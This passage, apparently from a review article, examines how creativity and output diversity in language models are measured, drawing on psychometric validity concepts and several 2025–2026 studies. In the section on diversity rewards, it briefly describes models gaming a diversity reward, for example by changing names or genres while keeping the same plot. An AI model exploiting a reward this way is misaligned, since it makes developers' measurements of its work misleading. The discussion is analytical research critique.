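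*One Model, Many Modes* searches for a set of system prompts that produce different outputs. A language model writes candidate prompts, and the method repeatedly adds the one whose outputs differ most from those of the default prompt and the prompts already chosen. It rejects any candidate whose outputs fall below a quality threshold. For each answer, it then picks one of the chosen prompts at random. Across three small open models and four tasks, a model judge's average diversity rating rose from 1.92 to 3.43 out of 5, while quality fell from 3.72 to 3.30.

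Novelty rose even more, from 1.00 to 3.34. However, the paper defines novelty as distance from the model's own usual answers, so the default was almost certain to score the minimum. The increase means that the new prompts produced answers that were unusual for the model, but those answers may not have been new to anyone else.

### Where the recovered variety comes from

If a prompt makes a model's answers more varied, the model may have had those answers all along, or the prompt may have supplied the variety. Entropy gives one way to separate the two. When a program picks a prompt at random for each answer,

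total entropy of the answers = average entropy for a fixed prompt + information the answers carry about the prompt

The last term can't exceed the entropy of the choice of prompt. Suppose a program picks one of eight invented people at random, with equal probability, and asks the model to name a use for a tin can as that person would. If the model always gives the same use for the same person and a different use for each person, its answers have an entropy of 3 bits. All of it comes from the program's choice, because the model still repeats a single answer to each prompt.

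The ideas can still come from the model. If a model told to play a beekeeper suggests turning the can into a smoker for calming bees, the model came up with the smoker, unless the prompt also mentioned smokers. The model contributes much less if a program gives it a random word to include in each story and it writes the same plot every time, with a turnip in one version and a bicycle in another. Embedding distance would rise, but the model would have shown only that it could insert a word.

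Moon and colleagues believe that their descriptions of invented people trigger ideas already in the model. Their design gives this some support. They created the descriptions without reference to any task and used the same ones on several tasks, so the descriptions can't have been written to contain uses for a tin can. But they do include occupations and interests, which probably suggest some uses more strongly than others.

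Verbalized sampling is better evidence of retained capacity, because its prompt does not specify the content of the answers. The same wording works for a joke about coffee and a story about a bear. The prompt does call for several answers, though, and the model writes each one with the earlier ones in context. NoveltyBench found that this kind of help was enough for three models to roughly match people.

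Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from verbalized sampling as smaller ones did. This may mean that the variety comes at least partly from the models, since they might all gain about equally if the prompt supplied it. Larger models may also gain more because they are better at following a complicated request.

The diversity score doesn't show whether the lists differ from one another. For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues collected 30 outputs as six lists of five. If a model wrote the same five poems in every list, only 75 of the 435 pairs of outputs would be identical, so the average distance across all pairs would still be 83% of the average distance among the five poems. A hundred people who used the prompt might then all receive the same five poems, which is more variety than a single shared poem but far less than a hundred different ones.

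Sometimes a model can describe variety that it doesn't produce. When asked to list American states with probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave figures close to how often each name occurs in a large collection of web text. But when asked to name a state, models kept answering with a few, such as California and Texas. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tests seven ways of correcting this, including telling a model that it had answered "3" in 94.5% of 200 runs and asking it to match the target. A simpler solution is to have the model write out the options and let ordinary software choose among them at random, so that the variety in which idea the user sees comes from the software, though the model still produces the ideas.

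Researchers can also alter the model instead of the prompt. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) changes the model's weights, the numbers learned during training. This reduced repetition within a model by 2.4% on the Alternative Uses Task. A related method that changes the model's internal activity reduced it by 6.6%. These gains can't have come from the content of a prompt, but they are very small compared with those from prompting.

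*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) reports that the narrowing appears to be concentrated in particular layers, and that restoring selected layers recovers diversity. This is encouraging for developers, but it is weak evidence that the post-trained model had kept the missing variety, because the variety may have come from the layers copied back from the base model.

### The case against relying on capacity

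Even if a model has kept all its creative capacity, most people will see only its default outputs. Someone who wants a bakery slogan will probably ask for one, without thinking to request five with probabilities or have the model answer as eight invented people. If thousands of bakers ask this way and get similar slogans, the model's ability to write others doesn't make those slogans more varied. Default diversity is therefore the right thing to measure for questions about how models affect culture, provided that researchers account for how users choose and edit the outputs.

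The prompts also take effort to write, and a person who asks for five stories must read all five to find the best. Each may be slightly worse than the story the model would have written if asked for only one.

Post-training may remove some variety altogether. Even with verbalized sampling, Tülu 3 remained about 15 points below its base model in diversity, and most of that gap was already present after training on examples. Some of the lost variety may be rambling that no reader would want. But Kirk and colleagues found that preference training made summaries of different posts slightly more alike, so changing the prompt might not remove that similarity either.

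*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that training can damage what a model does on request as well as what it does by default, though it studied cultural values rather than creativity. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side on questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as an individualist one and a collectivist one. The models soon chose that side by default on nearly all new questions. With more training, they increasingly chose it even when told explicitly to answer from the other point of view.

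A model might fail to follow the instruction because it won't or because it can't. To find out which, the researchers described a point of view and asked the model which answer fitted it. On most of the questions where the instruction had failed, the model couldn't identify the right answer either, so refusal explained only a small share of the failures.

But brief training restored the ability in Llama models that had almost completely stopped following such instructions. The researchers trained the models to identify which answer matched which view. On new questions, the models' success at both identifying and following the other view rose from near zero to over 90%, while their default answers barely changed. The two tasks use similar wording, so the models may partly have learned how to do the test. Still, if this much can return after so little training, a model that fails to follow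 an instruction hasn't necessarily lost the ability to do so.

This experiment was also much harsher than ordinary post-training. Every training question favoured the same side, whereas developers don't usually train a model to write only one kind of story.

### How to tell suppression from loss

A language model gives every possible token some probability, so no story becomes strictly impossible. For a model to lose a kind of story must therefore mean that no practical prompt will produce a good one.

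To test this, researchers could sort a base model's stories into kinds, such as ghost stories told by the ghost, and keep the kinds that readers like. They could then ask the post-trained model for many stories, using prompts that request variety without describing any of these kinds. If a kind reappears, and readers who don't know which model wrote each story like the new stories as much as the old ones, post-training only suppressed it.

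If a kind of story doesn't reappear, the researchers could ask the model for it by name. A good ghost story, for example, would show that the model can still write one, although the idea would have come from the prompt. A bad one would suggest that the model had lost the ability, but Dierking and colleagues' results are a reason to try brief retraining before concluding this.

The retraining should leave out some kinds of story. If researchers train the model on a few ghost stories and it then writes good ghost stories, the retraining may have taught it to. If it also starts writing other kinds that the base model wrote but the retraining left out, the ability to write those kinds had probably survived. It would help to give the same training to a model that never wrote such stories and see whether it learns more slowly. Psychologists use the same comparison to study memory, since people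 can often relearn a list of words they have forgotten faster than they can learn a new one.

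## Which lessons from psychological testing apply to models

Psychologists have spent decades finding out how divergent thinking scores can mislead. Most of their practical advice also applies to testing language models, though sometimes for different reasons. Their statistical methods are harder to transfer, because the methods assume a group of separate people who each take the test once.

### Quantity, appropriateness and instructions

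Psychologists control for the number of ideas because longer lists tend to score higher. Rewarding quantity can make sense for people, since Torrance considered producing many ideas part of being creative. The case is weaker for models, which can keep listing uses for a brick for as long as they are run. In *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026), a GPT model gave more than twice as many uses as people did. *TeamLLM* (2026) notes that counts of ideas and categories do little to distinguish models, because they all tend to write a lot.

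Collecting the same number of outputs from each model doesn't fully solve the problem. If one model answers each of ten requests with a single use and another answers each with a list of five, the second has fifty chances to produce a different idea instead of ten. Researchers can ask for one idea per reply, or split the lists and compare equal numbers of ideas.

Scoring appropriateness along with originality matters even more for models than for people. People usually don't write down ideas that make no sense, such as boiling a brick for soup. Sampling software has no such filter, and at high temperatures it can produce gibberish. *One Model, Many Modes* defines quality, diversity and novelty separately because varied answers can be conventional and unusual ones can be incoherent.

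Instructions strongly affect models' scores. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) scored the originality of several models' answers under ten prompts. These are the averages for five models under the plain prompt and under one that assigned a persona.

| Model | Plain prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.03 | 4.34 |
| GPT 5.1 Thinking | 3.62 | 4.25 |
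| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.50 | 4.26 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 | 3.38 | 3.73 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.30 | 3.84 |

The persona raised Claude's score by 0.76, more than the 0.53 gap between Claude and Gemini under the plain prompt. It also moved Gemma ahead of DeepSeek. Researchers who claim that one model is more original than another should therefore state which prompt they used.

Researchers can test every model under several prompts and report the range of scores, because a model can repeat a task without its earlier answers affecting the new ones. This is an advantage over testing people, since someone who has already listed uses for a brick will be influenced by that list when repeating the task under a second instruction.

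### Domains and general capability

Baer argued that no general test of creativity can be valid because people's creativity is specific to each field. Models seem to be less specialised. In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested 83 models released between 2024 and 2026 on 67 collections of creative tasks, grouped into six domains such as brainstorming, stories and humour. They used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that could explain a set of correlations. A single factor explained 81.5% of the variation in the models' domain scores. This factor also appeared when they used only tasks scored by formulas, so it isn't just a result of preferences shared by the models used as judges.

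Metrics still need to be validated in each domain. Even if creative ability were completely general among models, a particular score could detect it in only one kind of work. The Creativity Index, for example, separated human-written film plots from model-written ones but couldn't separate unconventional from conventional solutions to practical problems.

The single factor might also be general capability. Beaty and colleagues found that models' overall creativity scores correlated at 0.62 with MMLU-Pro, the test of knowledge and reasoning, and at 0.55 with letter puzzles that test reasoning. Among people, the average correlation between intelligence and divergent thinking is only about 0.25. Squaring these correlations suggests that general ability accounts for up to 38% of the variation in models' scores, compared with about 6% in people's. Controlling for general ability is therefore more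 important with models.

The researchers offer two kinds of evidence that their benchmark measures something more. First, a model's benchmark score predicted how closely its ratings of 1,862 answers to creativity tasks matched human ratings, with a correlation of 0.34 after they controlled for reasoning and knowledge. However, judging creative answers is a different skill from producing them.

The second kind is experimental. The researchers told 18 models either to "be creative" or to "be effective" on five tasks. The creative instruction raised scores by 1.40 times the standard deviation of the models' changes. Turning on extended reasoning in ten models raised scores by only 0.34 on the same scale. Nearly all the answers remained valid, so the creative instruction didn't just produce nonsense. But the researchers used embeddings to score these tasks for novelty and diversity, and the instruction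 could make answers less similar to one another without making readers like them more.

### Many samples from one model

Evidence that human tests are valid comes mostly from differences among people. When psychologists report that divergent thinking correlates at 0.17 with creative achievement, each person is one case. A language model is a probability distribution that researchers can sample thousands of times, but all those samples describe one model.

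Collecting more samples from each model makes its score more precise but doesn't increase the number of models being compared. Suppose a researcher collects a thousand stories from each of ten models and finds that diversity correlates at 0.50 with readers' ratings of the models' creativity. Because the correlation is calculated across only ten models, its true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.19 to 0.86.

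A correlation within one model can also differ from the correlation across models. People make more mistakes when they type faster than usual, but fast typists may still make fewer mistakes than slow ones. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* reports a correlation between semantic entropy and novelty, calculated separately for each model. This suggests that a model tends to write more novel solutions to problems on which its entropy is higher, but it doesn't show that models with higher entropy are more creative than other models.

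Related models are also not independent cases. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them based on very few pre-trained ones. If a study tested eight models from each of ten families and all 80 were independent, an observed correlation of 0.40 would be compatible with a true value from 0.20 to 0.57. If models in the same family scored almost identically, the 80 would carry about as much information as ten, and the range would be −0.31 to 0.82. The same caution applies to the single creativity factor because many of the 83 models share a developer.

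Sühr and colleagues also note that researchers haven't agreed on whether a model is more like a person or a population. The better comparison probably depends on the claim being tested. Researchers should compare a model's answers with one person's repeated answers to learn whether the model repeats itself more than a person does, although the person will remember their earlier answers. If the claim is that a city that relies on one model will have less variety, they should compare the model's answers with those of many people.

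### When equal scores mean different things

Suppose a woman and a language model both score 80 on the Divergent Association Task. To conclude that they are equally creative, a researcher has to assume measurement invariance, which means that a score reflects the same level of the attribute in both groups. Sühr and colleagues give the formal definition. If *X* is the score, *ξ* is the true level of the attribute and *g* is the group, then the distribution of scores must satisfy

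*F*(*X* | *ξ*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ*)

Once you know someone's true level, in other words, knowing their group shouldn't change what score you expect. A simple model shows how this can fail:

score = *α* + *λξ* + random error

Here *α* is the score when the attribute is zero, and *λ* is how much the score rises with each unit of the attribute. Suppose *α* is 50 for people and 70 for models, because models have larger vocabularies, and *λ* is 10 for both. A score of 80 then corresponds to a creativity of 3 in a person but only 1 in a model. Researchers could still compare people with people and models with models. If *λ* were 10 for people and 5 for models, differences in score would not be comparable between the groups either, because a ten-point difference would be one unit of creativity among people and two among models.

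The clearest failures come from personality questionnaires. *GYROval* (2026) describes a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 questionnaires. People who agree that they are talkative tend to disagree that they are quiet, so their scores on such opposite statements had correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. In models, the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81. The models' answers mostly reflected a tendency to agree or disagree regardless of the statement's content.

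Consistent answers don't rule out this problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier test in which three models' answers scored well on the usual measure of consistency but didn't have the structure that the personality theory predicts. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) found that 17 models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality did not match their behaviour on practical tasks, and sometimes correlated negatively with it.

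Creativity tests might work better than agree-or-disagree questionnaires, because a test-taker can't list uses for a brick by agreeing with every statement. But they fail in other ways. For example, a greedy algorithm outscores both people and language models at naming nouns that are distant in meaning.

Beaty and colleagues compared 201 people with 80 models on five creative tasks and report that the best person still outscored the best model. They also found that scores on different tasks were more strongly correlated among models than among people. This may mean that the tasks partly measure something different in models, such as general capability. It could also happen if the tasks measure the same thing in both groups but ability varies more among models, since a wider spread raises correlations. Until researchers test whether the tasks measure the same thing in both groups (measurement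 invariance), the comparison does not necessarily show who is more creative.

Claiming that models are less creative than people requires an assumption about a hidden attribute, but some comparisons don't. For example, Wenger and Kenett found that different models' answers were more alike than different people's. This finding is about the answers themselves, though the comparison must still treat length and format fairly.

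### Causes and correlations

Cronbach and Meehl's approach relies on a network of predictions, mostly about correlations. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposed a simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores.

Children's shoe sizes, for example, correlate with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. Under the causal definition, shoe size is not a reading test, because learning to read doesn't make anyone's feet grow. A researcher who relies on correlations can reach the same conclusion, but only if they think to control for age.

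Suppose a researcher says that the entropy of a model's outputs measures its creativity. On the correlational approach, she should predict that models with higher entropy will produce work that readers find more original and appropriate, even after she controls for length, errors and general capability. On the causal approach, she also has to say what creativity is in a model and show that changing it changes the entropy.

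Temperature is an obvious difficulty because raising it increases entropy without changing what the model has learned, but researchers can keep it fixed. Preference training is a harder case because it can greatly reduce the variety of a model's default outputs without a matching loss of creative capacity, as Tülu 3's poems illustrated.

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) considers the causal definition too demanding. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have an attribute such as reasoning, and researchers who study models' internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrower things, such as addition or a particular landmark. He recommends writing down a network of expected correlations before designing a benchmark. He concedes that correlations can't establish causes, but argues that if a causal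 structure exists, it should produce systematic correlations.

The two approaches may be compatible. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses a causal account to explain what validity is, and a separate account, based on arguments from evidence, to decide which conclusions a score supports.

The causal approach is in one respect more practical for models than for people because, as Sühr and colleagues point out, researchers can intervene on models directly. Unlike people, models can also be copied. Researchers could train copies of one base model on different amounts of inventive fiction and have readers confirm that some copies can write a wider range of good stories. If entropy rose in those copies, with the same prompt and temperature, that would be much better evidence that entropy reflects this ability than a correlation across unrelated models.

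### Borrowed labels

Researchers often name their metrics after psychologists' scores. *TeamLLM* uses "fluency" in nearly the psychological sense, for the number of reasonable responses. *CLIN* uses it for the way related words cluster in a text. Tutone and colleagues asked volunteers to rate "linguistic smoothness and ease of idea generation" as a single quality, which combines the psychological meaning of fluency with the ordinary one. Moon and colleagues use the term for Shannon entropy.

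Entropy and the number of ideas can move in opposite directions. A model that gives two uses for a brick equally often has an entropy of 1 bit. A model that gives one use 90% of the time and ten others 1% of the time each has eleven ideas but an entropy of 0.80 bits. The second model would score higher on ideational fluency if it listed every use it could produce, but lower if fluency were measured by entropy.

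Moon and colleagues also use "flexibility" for two different measures. On the Alternative Uses Task, it is the number of categories divided by the number of valid uses. On everyday requests and the Divergent Association Task, it is the Vendi score. Their best method raised the Vendi score on everyday requests from 1.39 to 2.81. The category measure rose too, but the two increases don't necessarily show that the same ability improved, because irrelevant answers can raise the Vendi score and the category count includes only valid answers.

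Naming a model metric after a trait measured in people also suggests that evidence for the human test supports the metric. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* argues that semantic entropy captures originality "as intended by" the Torrance tests, citing its modest correlations with judged novelty. But Torrance's follow-up studies of schoolchildren give no reason to expect semantic entropy to predict anything.

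### Diversity as a training reward

When developers use a diversity score as a reward during training, earlier evidence that the score was valid may no longer apply. Suppose that in ordinary stories, unusual character names tend to go with unusual plots. Counting unusual names would then be a reasonable way to find original stories. But a model rewarded for unusual names can learn to change the names and keep the plot. Something similar seems to have happened in Lee and colleagues' mathematics experiment, where a judge not used in training found fewer methods after training with the diversity reward than before.

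A common precaution is to reward quality as well as diversity. *Creative Priming* (2026) includes a baseline that multiplies each response's quality by its diversity, so that varied nonsense scores zero. The product can still favour a mediocre response over a better one. A response with quality 0.5 and diversity 0.6 scores 0.30, while one with quality 0.9 and diversity 0.3 scores 0.27.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* uses a threshold instead. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to write groups of stories for the same prompt. A story first earns points for following the prompt, being complete, and containing no commentary about itself. It must earn enough of these points before it can also receive a reward for differing from the others in genre, style, tone, and the names of people and places. The researchers didn't reward differences in wording or embeddings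 because a model could exploit such rewards too easily.

To see how the genre reward works, imagine a group of nine stories and the study's nine genres. The ideal is one story per genre. If *c* stories share a genre, each of them gets a genre score of

1 − (*c* − 1) / 8

Three mysteries would score 0.75 each, and nine would score 0. But a model could get the full score by telling the same plot in nine genres. The reward for new names has the same weakness. The researchers limited one way to inflate the score by adjusting the formula so that a model gains little from filling a story with names.

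The training raised diversity scores by more than 9% on average compared with other methods, while preserving quality. Embedding distance also rose, which is encouraging because the researchers hadn't rewarded it. Human judgments were less clear-cut, since one of the training methods did relatively worse on diversity when people judged it than when it was scored by the automatic metric. More diversity at the same quality doesn't necessarily mean more creativity.

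*Training Emergent Joint Associations* (2025) rewards a model for making associations between concepts, as judged by a language model. On a sample of stories, the reward correlated at 0.78 with people's creativity ratings. This strong correlation means that stories the judge scored higher also tended to get higher ratings from people. It doesn't show that training raised people's ratings. Testing that would require raters to compare stories from before and after training without knowing which were which.

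*CreativeInstruct* (2026) combined text from base and post-trained models to make examples, then trained a model on them. People preferred the trained model's creativity. The training didn't reward a diversity score, so the model had less opportunity to exploit one.

Rewarding a model for an unusual answer makes it more likely to give that answer again, which makes the answer less unusual. *Creative Priming* tries to avoid this by leaving the model that writes the answers unchanged. It instead uses the reward to train a second model, which writes a short text that goes into the first model's prompt.

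### What a good validation would look like

Researchers also measure attributes other than creativity without much evidence of validity. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

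The 53.4% figure may be too high, because the reviewers counted papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for similar attributes. All these percentages are approximate, because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately.

Bean and colleagues recommend that researchers define the attribute, then measure it "and only" it. Campbell and Fiske's matrix of correlations is a good way to check the second part. Suppose a researcher wants to show that semantic entropy measures creative range, meaning the variety of original and appropriate ideas a model offers, rather than variety of wording. She measures both attributes in a hundred unrelated models, using three methods:

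- **Formulas:** semantic entropy for creative range, and distinct-2 for wording.
- **Human raters:** how many good and different ideas a response set contains, and how varied its wording is.
- **Separate tasks:** how many working solutions the model finds to a practical problem, and how many acceptable paraphrases it can write of one sentence.

The table gives invented correlations, with those between different measures of the same attribute in bold.

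| | Range, formula | Wording, formula | Range, raters | Wording, raters | Range, task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, formula | 0.31 | | | | |
| Range, raters | **0.56** | 0.17 | | | |
| Wording, raters | 0.15 | **0.49** | 0.33 | | |
| Range, task | **0.49** | 0.15 | **0.56** | 0.15 | |
| Wording, task | 0.15 | **0.49** | 0.17 | **0.49** | 0.24 |

This pattern would support semantic entropy. It correlates well with the other two measures of creative range, at 0.56 and 0.49. It correlates less with the measures of wording, at 0.15 with both the raters' and the task's measures and at 0.31 with distinct-2, even though the distinct-2 formula uses the same outputs. Campbell and Fiske also wanted the attributes to be related in the same pattern whichever methods are used, but checking this takes at least three attributes. General capability would be a good third one.

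Above all, researchers need to start comparing each metric with other formulas. Semantic entropy's correlation of 0.56 with human raters would be much less impressive if it also correlated at 0.75 with distinct-2. Campbell and Fiske found this problem in a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings seemed to reflect a general opinion of each child more than courtesy in particular.
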